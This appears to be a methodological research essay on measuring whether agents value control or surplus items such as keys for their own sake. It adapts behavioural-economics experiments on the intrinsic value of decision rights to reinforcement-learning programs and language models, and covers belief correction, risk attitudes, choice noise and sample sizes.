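The right to make a decision is a means, like a key. It helps people get the outcome they want, but they may also value it for itself. To test whether they do, economists first have to remove its usefulness.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the intrinsic value of control from its usefulness by having people price the consequences of a decision separately from the decision. In each pair, one person, the owner, started with the right to run a risky project and could give that right to a partner. Whoever ran the project bought a chance of success and chose between two versions, one usually better for the owner and the other usually better for the partner. The owner stated the lowest chance of success at which she would let the partner take over. At that minimum, she should find keeping control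 and giving it up equally good.

In one version of the game, success pays the owner 220 points if she runs the project her way and 190 if her partner runs it his way, while failure pays her 100 either way. Suppose she would spend 25 points to buy a 50% chance of success. Keeping control gives her an even chance of 195 or 75 points, an average of 135. Suppose also that she would hand over control only if the partner buys at least a 60% chance of success. At that minimum, handing over gives her a 60% chance of 190 points and a 40% chance of 100, an average of 154. She treats the two gambles as equally good, although handing over is worth 19 points more on average.

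An unusual attitude to risk might explain some of that gap. Bartling and colleagues therefore asked each owner later to price both gambles, mixed in with those from nine other versions of the game, without telling her that they came from her own choices. On average, the 69 owners priced the gambles from handing over control 16.7% higher than those from keeping it. The average difference was positive for 83% of the owners, and the difference appeared in all ten versions. Because the same person priced both gambles, her attitude to risk affected both prices. Her beliefs about the partner hardly mattered, since she set her minimum without having to guess what he would do.

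The owners might still have believed that they were luckier when they were in charge. Bartling and colleagues tested this by letting people pay to roll the dice that settled their own gambles, and 91% of the owners would pay nothing. The few who paid did not value control noticeably more than the others did.

The premium could also come from a wish for power over the partner or for independence from him. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan and, in some sessions, replaced the partner with a computer program. People in both countries valued control, and the only significant motive was a wish to carry out their own decisions. Experiments like this one are needed because subtracting use value from a price doesn't show what makes up the rest.

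Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, removed the usefulness of choosing more directly, by making the options equally attractive to each participant. Each participant made ten choices between two lotteries. One always gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers adjusted after every choice to estimate the prize that would make the two lotteries equally attractive to that person. For someone who cares only about the average, that prize is 2,100 points. The researchers then offered the matched pair and asked what the participant would pay to choose between the two lotteries instead of leaving the choice to a stranger.

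A person who finds two lotteries equally good loses nothing by letting a stranger choose between them, whatever she expects the stranger to do. Yet the 1,395 participants would pay an average of 70 points to choose for themselves, or 4.8% of the expected utility of the choice. About 55% would pay something, 19% would pay nothing, and 27% would want to be paid to choose. If the offers hadn't included bonuses for choosing, the last group would have looked indifferent.

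The matching can't be exact. If one lottery is worth 10 points more to a participant than the other, and the stranger chooses at random, choosing for herself is worth 5 points. Freundt and colleagues estimated the likely size of this leftover use value from the consistency of each person's ten choices. For reasonably consistent choosers, it was less than 1% of the utility from the lotteries, too little to explain what they paid.

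### Correcting for what people believe

Even when the options are equal, people may mistakenly believe that whichever one they pick is more likely to win. Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, measured both this belief and how much people would pay to make the choice themselves. Their 138 participants first spent five minutes adding numbers and five minutes counting letters, earning 10 cents for each correct answer. Nearly all preferred adding, which earned them about €1.80 more. They then had to do one of the two jobs again, and chose between "Task A" and "Task B" without knowing which was which. Participants could bid up to 50 cents to have their own blind choice count instead of another participant's equally blind one.

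The average bid was 18.82 cents. Just over a quarter of the participants believed that choosing for themselves made them more likely to get the job they wanted, and they bid 26.42 cents on average, compared with 16.14 for everyone else. Participants who correctly believed the chance was 50% regardless of who chose still bid 15.14 cents on average. Mistaken beliefs and a liking for control both seem to raise bids, although the link between belief and bid is a correlation, and some other trait might produce both.

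How much each contributes is harder to establish. Sloof and von Siemens multiply each person's believed advantage by the money at stake (*qV* in the equation) and get an average of 8.26 cents. They conclude that illusory beliefs might explain at least 44% of the average bid. That calculation assumes that people pay in full for the advantage they believe they have. With €1.80 at stake, each extra percentage point of believed advantage should then add about 1.8 cents to a bid, but in their regression it adds about 0.5. If everyone instead bid like the people with accurate beliefs, the average bid would fall from 18.82 to 15.14 cents, which puts the share at 20%. Errors in the stated beliefs and the 50-cent ceiling on bids would both make beliefs look less important than they are, so the true share could be between 20% and 44% or somewhat outside that range.

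If experimenters can measure a belief, they can subtract its effect from the performance an agent sacrifices. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) provides an example that closely fits the equation. In each round, participants tried to pick the better of two shapes for a prize of £10. There was no pattern to learn, so they were right half the time and their expected payoff was £5 a round. They could let a computer program choose instead, and they always knew its success rate and fee. On average, the 50 participants let the program choose only when its expected payoff reached £8.15, so they gave up £3.15 to choose for themselves.

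Participants also thought they were right 56.7% of the time. At stakes of £10, a believed advantage of 6.7 percentage points is worth about 67p. Subtracting each person's own figure lowered the premium to £2.50. When participants were trying to avoid losing £10 rather than to win it, the same correction lowered the premium from £4.18 to £3.53. The loss figures are less reliable, because individual switching points had a standard deviation of £7.23. That is impossible if they all lay between −£10 and £0, so some must have been extrapolated beyond any offer the participants saw.

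In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) had each participant preview quiz questions and estimate the chance that she would answer her own correctly and that a partner would answer his. Participants did not yet know what the estimates were for. Each later chose, ten times, whether to win $20 if she got a certain question right or if her partner got a different one right. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. The participants did so 59.9% of the time, and overconfidence explained about two thirds of the excess. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues quote different figures from the published version, in which participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time when their stated beliefs justified only 56.4%. By those figures, beliefs explain less than half of the excess. In both versions, the control premium was 8% to 15%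 of expected earnings.

To encourage honesty, Owens and colleagues paid for the estimates with a method similar to the truthful bidding procedure. The participant states her probability of answering the question correctly, and a computer draws another probability at random. If hers is higher, she wins $20 for a correct answer. Otherwise she gets a lottery ticket that wins $20 with the probability drawn. Someone who thinks her chance is 60% but says 80% will sometimes miss a 70% ticket, so exaggerating costs her money on average.

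This works only if she doesn't mind whether her winnings come from her own answer or from a lottery. If she values relying on herself as much as five extra percentage points, she does best by stating 65%. The experimenter will then record part of her liking for control as overconfidence and subtract it. Owens and colleagues acknowledge this bias and conclude that their estimate is probably too low. They also found that participants who never stated probabilities bet on themselves more often. Seeing their own estimates on the screen may have made the other participants reluctant to choose the worse bet.

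### When intrinsic value grows with the stakes

The stakes test assumes that intrinsic value stays the same when the chests become more valuable. But the intrinsic value people place on control apparently rises with the stakes. When Bartling and colleagues repeated five of their games with every payoff and cost doubled, the value of control roughly doubled too.

Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, found the same pattern in an experiment modelled on contracts that let an electricity company switch off a customer's air conditioning. Participants earned $1 for each word they found in a grid, and could pay to have 60 seconds instead of 30. On average, they were willing to pay $2.66 for the extra time. They then considered a lottery with an 80% chance of being allowed to buy the extra time for $1.25 and a 20% chance of not being allowed to buy it. Korting asked what guaranteed price they would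 accept to avoid the lottery.

A person who doesn't care about control and weighs probabilities correctly should accept at most

0.8 × $1.25 + 0.2 × $2.66 = $1.53.

Korting also allowed for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities, which raises this benchmark to about $1.61. The 180 participants in the final sample would pay an average of $0.29 more than their benchmarks. When Korting doubled both the reward per word and the low price of the extra time, the excess rose to $0.59, after a correction for answers that reached the top of the price list.

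Applying the stakes test to these figures gives an intrinsic value of 2 × $0.29 − $0.59 = −$0.01. An experimenter who relied on the test would conclude that people place no value on control and merely overrate its usefulness. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an intrinsic value that is a fixed share of the stakes would produce the same numbers. If intrinsic value has a constant part *w*₀ and a part *kV* that grows with the stakes, then

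accepted price = *w*₀ + (*k* + *q*)*V*.

The slope is now the sum of *k* and *q*, so varying the stakes cannot separate them. A sacrifice that stays above zero when there is nothing to win is still hard to explain by a mistaken belief about the chests. But a line through zero is compatible with a strong intrinsic value.

Korting's participants may have valued control, made a mistake, or both. In a follow-up question, they compared the lottery with a version that, instead of banning them from buying extra time, set the price just above what they had said the time was worth to them. They should never pay that price, so the two lotteries should be equally good. But 70% preferred to have the option, and many explained that they liked being able to buy the time even at a bad price. They may have liked having options, or vaguely expected that this one might turn out useful. Doubling the chance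 of losing control raised the premium to $0.53, but this doesn't show which motive they had, since either should have twice the effect when the loss is twice as likely.

Another comparison suggests that part of the premium is unrelated to control. Some participants faced a lottery in which even the higher price was low enough to be worth paying, so they would get the extra time whatever happened. They still accepted a guaranteed price about 8% above the prediction. Subtracting this from the 17% premium in the main lottery leaves 9%, which Korting treats as a lower bound on the premium for control. Like a sham item, this lottery shows how far people exceed the benchmark when they have no control to lose.

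The results of Bartling and colleagues are better evidence that intrinsic value itself can grow. In their experiment, beliefs about the partner couldn't raise the premium and few people thought they were luckier, yet the premium doubled. But both experiments doubled nearly all the money in the game, and participants may simply have thought in percentages.

Suppose red keys open only red chests, and the experimenter raises the reward in blue chests alone. An agent whose attachment to keys scales with the general level of reward will give up more reward for a red key, while an agent with a mistaken belief about red chests will not. If the agent gives up more only when red chests become more valuable, it may be overestimating how useful red keys are, or its attachment to them may depend on the value of the chests they used to open. To separate these two explanations, the experimenter has to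 measure or change the agent's beliefs while keeping the rewards fixed.

### Risk attitudes

The equation also assumes that a 20% chance of 10 points is worth exactly 2 points to the agent. Suppose instead that an agent values points by their square root, so that each additional point matters less to it. It has 20 points, and a key would give it a 20% chance of opening another 10-point chest. Solving

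0.8√(20 − *c*) + 0.2√(30 − *c*) = √20

gives a highest acceptable charge of 1.83 points, because the agent dislikes swapping certain points for a gamble. Now suppose it expects to finish with 30 points but has a 20% chance of ending up with 20 unless it carries a spare key. The spare is again worth 2 points on average, but the agent will pay 2.16 for it as insurance. An experimenter who ignored risk would record an intrinsic value of −0.17 in the first situation and 0.16 in the second, although the agent places no intrinsic value on keys in either.

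Training a program to maximize average total reward gives it no reason to avoid risk, but it may avoid risk anyway, and a language model may imitate human caution. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used a separate gambling task to estimate each participant's aversion to risk and to losses. They included both in their model of when people handed over the choice, and neither had a significant effect. Giving an artificial agent similar gambles for coins would show whether its results need to be corrected for these aversions.

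The quiz experiment avoided the problem by making every bet pay either $20 or nothing, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose the bet with the better chance, however much she dislikes risk. An experimenter can likewise make taking a key lower the agent's chance of success. For example, the agent might have a 65% chance of opening the last chest if it leaves the key and a 61% chance if it takes the key. Taking the key would then mean giving up four percentage points, or 0.4 points on average when the chest is worth 10 points.

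The expected result of the stakes test also changes when the agent must give up some probability of getting the chest to obtain the key. A risk-neutral agent will give up at most *w*/*V* + *q*, where *w* is the key's intrinsic value to the agent, *V* is the chest's value, and *q* is the probability the agent mistakenly believes the key adds. If the agent places a fixed intrinsic value of 0.4 points on the key, it will give up at most four percentage points when the chest is worth 10 points, but only 0.8 when it is worth 50. If the agent instead mistakenly believes the key adds four percentage points, its limit is four at any stakes. This method requires the agent to treat small differences in probability accurately, which many people don't.

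Bartling and colleagues' method of valuing gambles separately also works for artificial agents. The experimenter works out the points and probabilities that follow from taking the key and from leaving it, then attaches the same two gambles to plain objects, such as coloured floor tiles. If an agent accepts the worse gamble when it comes with a key but not when it comes with a tile, its attitude to risk can't explain the difference, but a belief that the key will improve the gamble still could.

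### Asking an artificial agent, or reading its predictions

The experimenter can ask a language model to estimate the probability that a key will open another chest, multiply that probability by the stakes, and subtract the result from what the model gives up to get the key. The quiz experiment suggests that stating a probability can change the choice that follows, so it's better to ask one copy of the model for the estimate and offer the key to another copy, with the same preceding text.

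Small errors in the model's stated probability matter at high stakes. If a model says 1% but acts on 2%, the correction is off by 0.1 points for a 10-point chest and by 0.5 points for a 50-point chest. The second error is larger than the intrinsic value of 0.4 in the example. The experimenter should therefore use stated beliefs to make the correction at low stakes, and use high stakes to check whether the points the model gives up rise as fast as its stated belief implies.

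A more serious difficulty is that an agent may not act on the belief it states. Most of Sloof and von Siemens's participants said that their blind choice had a 50% chance of success. Yet 80% of those who preferred adding numbers chose Task A, perhaps because adding had come first in the session. They seem to have followed a hunch that many of them didn't report. A language model could similarly repeat the prompt's statement that the key is useless and still choose as if keys usually help.

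Rewarding accuracy, as Owens and colleagues did, helps only if the model's answers depend on the points it expects to earn. Asking about sham items as well will show whether the model tends to give answers above zero regardless of the item.

A maze program can't answer questions, but many such programs have a critic, a component that predicts future reward. The experimenter can add a surplus key to the program's inventory and see whether the prediction rises. If the program gives up 0.4 points for the key and the prediction rises by the same amount, a mistaken expectation is enough to explain the sacrifice. If the prediction doesn't change, the cause is more likely to be an intrinsic value or a habit.

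The critic's estimates may not reflect the beliefs that drive the program's actions, because in many designs the critic is there to help during training and a separate part of the network chooses the moves. The experimenter can instead train a small classifier, like the one Arghal and colleagues used, to read from the network's internal activity whether the program expects to have another chest to open. Such readings are rough, and a classifier can pick up information that the network holds but doesn't use. To check for this, the experimenter can alter the internal activity so that the classifier's reading changes, and see whether the amount of end-goal performance the program sacrifices changes too. The result is only suggestive, since the alteration may affect other things.

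### Letting the agent see that the key opens nothing

The experimenter can try to correct the agent's belief instead of measuring it. Before the offer, the agent could try a surplus key on every chest, or search the whole maze and find no chests left. A language model could read a record of earlier rounds in which the spare key was never any use. The experimenter could also tell it that this is the final round, which rules out later uses. If the agent then sacrifices no end-goal performance for the key, its earlier sacrifice was for an expected use. If it still sacrifices some, intrinsic value becomes a better explanation.

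Weak beliefs can take a long time to disappear. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that surplus keys work in this kind of maze, and that if they do, each has an 8% chance of opening a chest. It then believes that a key raises its chance of opening a chest by four percentage points. If it reasons correctly, ten failures will reduce this to 2.4 percentage points, and 50 failures will reduce it to about 0.1. With 10 points at stake, an agent that places no intrinsic value on keys should be willing to sacrifice up to 0.4 points for one at first, 0.24 after ten failures, and about 0.01 after 50. An experimenter who stopped after ten failures would mistake the remaining 0.24 for intrinsic value. Repeated measurements are more informative than a single one, because the sacrifice should level off above zero if the agent values keys intrinsically.

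Many agents can't learn from what they see during a test. If an agent's network is frozen and has no memory, it can't learn that the keys have stopped working, so when it keeps giving up the same amount of end-goal performance for them, this shows only that the agent hasn't changed. Agents that gather shields after the danger has passed may likewise not have registered the change. The experimenter can check by letting the agent try another object, such as a lever, that has stopped working. If the agent gives up on the lever but not on the key, it can use this kind of evidence.

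Allowing the network to update brings back the problem of learning during the test. Fifty useless keys may correct the mistaken belief, but they may also weaken an attachment that never depended on the keys' usefulness. Showing the failures without penalizing the program for taking keys reduces this risk, although any lost time can still weaken the attachment.

### Making the outcomes equal

Freundt and colleagues' approach works without measuring or correcting the agent's belief. In a maze, the experimenter can give the agent a reward whenever a chest stays shut, and set the reward so that the agent values this outcome as much as opening the chest. A key then has no use value, even if the agent is certain that it will open the chest.

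The experimenter should use the agent's own choices to set the size of the consolation. With no keys present, the experimenter places an open chest at one end of a corridor and a pile of coins at the other, then adjusts the number of coins until the agent goes each way half the time. Suppose the chest is worth 10 points to the agent and the coins are worth 9.5. The key can then gain the agent at most half a point, so an agent that believes the key adds four percentage points to its chance of opening the chest should give up only 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 points for it. Even a rough match therefore removes nearly all of the sacrifice that a weak mistaken belief would cause. An agent convinced that the key always works would still give up as much as half a point, so the match has to be closer if the agent may hold strong beliefs.

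The score guarantee must not cover the deduction for taking a key. If the experimenter guarantees the agent the same final score whatever it does, this removes the deduction along with the key's usefulness, and an agent that is indifferent to keys may take them however large the listed deduction is.

Equal outcomes also help only if the agent takes them into account. An agent that has always found shut chests worthless may ignore the consolation reward and pay for the key as before. The experimenter can teach it about consolation rewards with other containers, such as boxes that open with a lever, and then check that it stops paying for the lever when the consolation reward matches the contents of the box. As with Freundt and colleagues' lotteries, matching the outcomes would not remove a belief in some other benefit. An agent that expects keys to open doors or count towards a final score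 still has a reason to pay for one.

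## Separating weak intrinsic value from noise

An agent that places no value on a surplus key, and expects no benefit from it, may still occasionally take the key by mistake and lose points each time. A single mistake looks the same as a deliberate choice to give up points for a key the agent values. Over many offers, the two produce different patterns, but an intrinsic value of half a point changes an agent's choices so little that ordinary errors can hide the effect or produce a similar one.

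### Four kinds of error

Ordinary choice noise affects choices most when the agent values the two options almost equally. In the logit model, the chance of taking the key falls smoothly from 100% at large bonuses to 0% at high charges.

A lapse is a choice that the agent makes without regard to the options, as when a person clicks without reading. Lapses are as common at a charge of 20 points as at a charge of 1, so the curve levels off before it reaches zero or 100%. If the agent lapses on a share *e* of offers and takes the key on a share *r* of those lapses, then

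P(take) = *er* + (1 − *e*) × *s*((*v* − *c*)/*t*),

where *v*, *c*, *t* and *s* are the key's value, its cost, the noise scale and the logistic function, as before. At very high charges the agent takes the key at the rate *er*, and at very large bonuses it refuses at the rate *e*(1 − *r*). Adding the two rates gives *e*, so a few extreme offers are enough to estimate how often the agent lapses.

Exploration left over from training can look like lapsing. Many programs learn by trying random actions, and the experimenter may forget to switch this off before the test. A program that moves at random on 10% of steps, with four moves to choose from, has a 2.5% chance of stepping at random onto a key beside its route, whether the experimenter deducts 1 point for taking the key or 5. If the key is three steps away and the program turns back after any stray step, the chance falls to about 1 in 64,000.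 Random steps therefore produce a curve that stays flat as the deduction grows but drops very steeply as the key gets farther away.

Some training methods instead encourage exploration by giving the agent a small bonus for varying its actions, as Mao and colleagues did. Such an agent tends to choose almost evenly between options that differ little in reward, so its leftover exploration produces the same S-shaped curve as choice noise.

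The experimenter can remove either kind of randomness by making the program always take the action it rates highest. This also removes information about how strong a preference is, because a program that would have taken a free key 51% of the time may now take it every time.

An agent is generally insensitive to cost if it gives too little weight to charges, whatever it gets in return. If it treats each charge as a tenth of its actual size, its accepted price for a key it values at half a point is 5 points. The trainers do lose those 5 points, but the agent would also give up as many as 20 points for a 2-point coin, so the loss is weak evidence of how much it values keys.

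The table shows how often four agents take a surplus key. The first three place no value on it. The lapsing agent tosses a fair coin on 20% of offers and otherwise makes almost no errors. The insensitive agent reacts to a tenth of any charge or bonus. Every agent except the lapsing one has a noise scale of 1 point.

| Agent | Bonus of 4 | Bonus of 1 | Free | Charge of 1 | Charge of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
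| Choice noise only | 98% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 2% |
| Lapses | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Insensitivity to cost | 60% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| Intrinsic value of 0.5 points | 99% | 82% | 62% | 38% | 3% |

An intrinsic value of half a point shifts the noise curve half a point to the right without changing its shape. The shifted and original curves are never more than about 12 percentage points apart.

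An agent that weighs charges correctly but has a noise scale of 10 points would produce the same curve as the insensitive agent. We can distinguish the two by their choices between coins, but not by their choices about keys. The noisy agent would pick a 4-point coin over a 1-point coin only 57% of the time, whereas an agent that only underweights charges and bonuses would pick it 95% of the time.

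### How errors imitate a price

Suppose an agent is offered a key in exchange for 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points, each equally often. It places no value on the key but takes it by mistake in 10% of offers at each level, so it gives up an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points per offer. An agent that values the key at 1.5 points and never makes a mistake takes it only when it has to give up 1 point, which is one offer in five, so it gives up an average of 0.2 points per offer. If we measured attachment by the average number of points given up, the agent with no interest in the key would seem more attached to it.

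When every offer requires an agent to give up points for a key, random mistakes can look like weak intrinsic value. An agent that doesn't value the key should always refuse, so its only possible mistake is to take it. These mistakes can't cancel out, and the more the agent makes, the more it seems to value keys. Bids have the same problem if the experimenter records negative ones as zero. If an agent values the key at nothing and its bids have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point, recording negative bids as zero raises its average bid from zero to 0.4 points.

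With negative prices, or bonuses, the agent can also err by refusing a key. Suppose the experimenter adds bonuses of 1 to 5 points, and the agent wrongly refuses 10% of them. It now takes half of all the keys, as many as an errorless agent that places no value on them. It also forgoes 0.3 points per bonus offer, which shows that it is careless with points in general. A simpler test compares 1-point charges with 1-point bonuses. An agent that places no value on keys and errs equally in both directions should accept the charge as often as it refuses the bonus. If it accepts 15% of the charges and refuses 5% of the bonuses, it is biased towards taking the key.

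That tendency to take keys could still be a habit of picking things up, which we can test by also offering a sham item. Suppose the agent takes keys in 10% of offers where doing so loses 1 to 5 points, and sham items in 4% of equivalent offers. If it gives up an average of 0.3 points per offer for keys and 0.12 for sham items, only the difference of 0.18 points is specific to keys.

Defining the accepted price by a 50% threshold provides some protection, because an agent that takes 10% of the keys never reaches the threshold. But this protection fails when lapses favour taking the key and the agent's other choices are noisy. Suppose an agent with a noise scale of 1 point places no value on the key but takes it automatically on a fifth of offers. With *e* = 0.2 and *r* = 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of taking the key at a charge of 0.51 points. The experimenter would record this as the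 accepted price, and could tell that it has nothing to do with keys only by finding the same accepted price for a sham item.

### How many choices a weak value requires

With a free key, the logit model gives a simple relation between how often the agent takes the key and what it is worth to the agent. The logarithm of the odds is *v*/*t*, so a rate of 55% means that

*v*/*t* = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2.

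The key is then worth a fifth of the noise scale, or 0.1 points for an agent with *t* = 0.5 and 0.4 points for one with *t* = 2.

To tell a rate of *p* from 50%, the number of choices required is

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)².

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At *p* = 0.55, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the experimenter needs about 780 choices.

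Comparing the key with a sham item takes more choices because the experimenter has to estimate both rates. If the agent takes free sham items 50% of the time and free keys 55% of the time, the experimenter needs about 1,565 choices for each, or 3,130 in all.

| *v*/*t* | Share of free keys taken | Choices to tell it from 50% | Choices per item, compared with a sham item taken 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
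| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 3,140 | about 6,280 |
| 0.2 | 55% | about 780 | about 1,565 |
| 0.5 | 62% | about 130 | about 260 |
| 1 | 73% | about 35 | about 70 |

For weak values, *n* is roughly 31 × (*t*/*v*)². Halving the noise *t* therefore cuts the number of choices needed to a quarter, as does looking for a value *v* twice as large. An experimenter with a limited budget may gain more by removing distractions from the maze, or by simplifying the prompt, than by collecting more data.

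These numbers hold only if every choice is independent. If an agent meets ten offers in each maze, and its choices within a maze are correlated at 0.3, each choice adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, which raises 780 choices to nearly 2,900. Using a new maze for every offer avoids the correction.

A non-significant result from a small sample does not show that the value is zero. With 100 free offers, an agent that takes a key 55% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of producing a significant result. A confidence interval is more useful here than a verdict on significance. Fifty-five keys out of 100 are compatible with true rates from about 45% to 65%, and so with values of *v*/*t* from about −0.2 to 0.6.

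### Errors that look like preferences in people

Economists have found that errors can produce an apparent preference, and the layout of the test can determine that preference's direction. *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) showed this for a widely reported finding that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk.

In the working-paper version, Andersson and colleagues recruited adults from the general Danish population for two online experiments. Participants made ten choices, listed in rows, between a safer lottery and a riskier one whose top prize rose from row to row. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safer lottery in the top rows and then switches to the riskier one. Researchers often count the safe choices and treat a high count as a sign of risk aversion.

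On the first list, that person should switch at the third row, after two safe choices. Now suppose she chooses at random on a share *e* of the rows. In the first two rows, an error can only remove a safe choice, but in the other eight it can only add one. On average she makes

2(1 − *e*/2) + 8(*e*/2) = 2 + 3*e*

safe choices, so errors alone make her look averse to risk. On the second list, the switch comes at the sixth row, and errors cancel out for someone who cares only about averages. Most people are somewhat averse to risk and switch later, so for them errors remove more safe choices than they add.

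Andersson and colleagues measured cognitive ability by the number of pattern puzzles that participants solved. People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people) but more on the second (0.11 among 1,142 of the same people). Both correlations are small but statistically significant. The same group can't be both more and less averse to risk, so at least one of the correlations has to come from the test. If people with lower scores made errors more often when choosing, that would explain both.

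The researchers then pooled the two lists and fitted a model of choice. When they assumed everyone's choices were equally noisy, higher ability went with slightly lower risk aversion. When they let the noise vary with ability, that relation was no longer significant, while the relation between ability and noise was very clear. The loss of significance adds little, since the relation was only marginally significant to begin with. The reversal between the two lists is much stronger evidence.

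A key test that offers only positive prices is an extreme version of the first list, because an agent with no interest in keys should refuse in every row. Errors are especially likely to distort comparisons between agents. A half-trained program makes more errors than a fully trained one, and a small language model usually makes more than a large one, so the less capable agent will seem more attached to keys. Andersson and colleagues recommend balanced lists and a model that estimates each person's noise. In a key test, this means matching every charge with an equal bonus and estimating *t* and *e* separately for each agent.

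### Mirror tasks

Balanced prices make errors cancel out, but they don't show how large the errors are when an agent has to work out what something is worth. A task with a known right answer shows their size. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, created such tasks for lotteries and called them mirrors.

Each lottery was a set of 100 boxes. In one, 90 boxes contained $25 and ten were empty. The participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. The mirror of this lottery used the same boxes, but the participant received the average of all 100, a certain $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk can't affect its worth. Anyone who values this one at $19 or $24 is therefore making a mistake.

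People usually value lotteries with a small chance of winning above their average payout, and lotteries with a large chance below it. Economists normally explain this as a preference or a distorted sense of probability. Oprea found the same pattern in the mirrors, at about the same strength, and people who showed it strongly in one task tended to show it strongly in the other. He concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value.

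Critics replied that the experiment was confusing. According to the research blog Data Colada, 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The median participant among the other 25% valued mirrors correctly and still valued lotteries in the usual way. About 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Oprea answered that the average valuations of mirrors show the pattern even among participants who made no comprehension errors. The median can be correct while the average shows the pattern if most of these participants valued mirrors accurately and a minority made large errors in the same direction.

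Data Colada also explains how confusion can push answers in that direction. A person who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually land well above $2.50 and well below $22.50, so she overvalues the small chance and undervalues the large one. Oprea and his critics agree that such errors can look like preferences, but disagree about how much of the earlier evidence they explain.

The same drift towards the middle would affect a test that uses keys. An agent that picks a random maximum price between 0 and 5 points will appear to value a surplus key at 2.5 points on average. If it makes a single random choice whether to take a free key, it will take the key half the time, which correctly suggests no preference. Single choices are therefore safer than long price lists when an agent may be confused.

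A mirror task would keep the calculation but remove the means. Suppose a key has a 20% chance of opening a 10-point chest. The experimenter could describe this to a language model as 100 chests, of which the key opens 20, with one chest drawn at random. In the mirror task, the model would see the same 100 chests and be asked to give up the same number of points, but it would receive the average value of the draw, 2 points, instead of a key. If the model will give up at most 2.6 points for the key and 2.4 in the mirror task, then calculation error accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 points it gives up beyond the key's expected value. The remaining 0.2 points could reflect an intrinsic value, a mistaken belief about keys or an attitude to risk.

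A surplus key would open none of the 100 chests, so its mirror would pay zero. Buying this mirror is a mistake and can't be collecting, because the agent gets no object. A sham item does give the agent an object, which it may buy because it likes objects. An agent that buys sham items but not mirrors probably has this habit, while an agent that buys both is probably confused about the offer.

The dispute over Oprea's experiment suggests checking that the agent understands the mirror as well as the key. If the mirror is harder to understand, the agent will make more errors with it, and subtracting them will hide a real intrinsic value. The experimenter should first ask the model what each purchase would pay, and compare the two prices only if the model answers both questions equally well. A maze program would need practice with mirrors during training, using objects other than keys.

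### Many values fit the same behaviour

Every correction so far relies on assumptions about how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. An observer sees only an agent's actions, but the paper divides the agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the agent's biases and errors.

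The basic theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given some planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. An agent that gives up 1 point for each surplus key may value each key at more than 1 point and choose well. It may also value the keys at nothing, or dislike them, and have a planner that buys them regardless. More data doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

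It is natural to reply that the simplest explanation is probably right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner, and they find that three absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and does so perfectly.
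- The agent wants the opposite of what it does at each moment, and always picks the worst option.

Any explanation has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, and some explanations add only a few lines to a bare description of that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases must be longer because it has to specify every bias in detail. The whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because an artificial one could make any explanation short.

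They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and the explanation about equally simple. The logit model has the same symmetry:

*s*((*v* − *c*)/*t*) = *s*((−*v* + *c*)/(−*t*)).

The left side describes an agent that likes keys, dislikes losing points and usually picks the better option, while the right side describes one that has the opposite preferences and usually picks the worse option. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues can't distinguish such agents either. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores as high for the goal of reaching cheese as a mouse that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance, but this works only once the researcher has decided which outcome counts as success.

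Looking inside the agent can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently. She stays in, either because she wants his money and judges from the cards that she will win, or because she wants to flatter him and judges from his manner that she will lose. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which she wanted, but only by assuming that those steps mean what they appear to mean. Researchers who read a network's internal activity for signs that it values keys make the same assumption.

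### What a price measurement assumes

Measuring how much end-goal performance an agent sacrifices for a key avoids the theorem by allowing only a narrow range of planners. The experimenter assumes that the agent weighs the key against the performance it would lose, makes errors of a few known kinds, and makes them in the same way for keys as for other objects. The experimenter can test most of these assumptions on objects whose value is already known.

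| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent prefers more points to fewer | It chooses the free one of two identical chests |
| Errors are symmetric around the point of indifference | It takes a 2-point coin half the time at a charge of 2 points |
| The agent gives charges their full weight | Its accepted price for coins rises by 1 point when they are worth 1 point more |
| Lapses are as common for keys as for sham items | It takes both at the same rate at very high charges, and refuses both at the same rate at very large bonuses |

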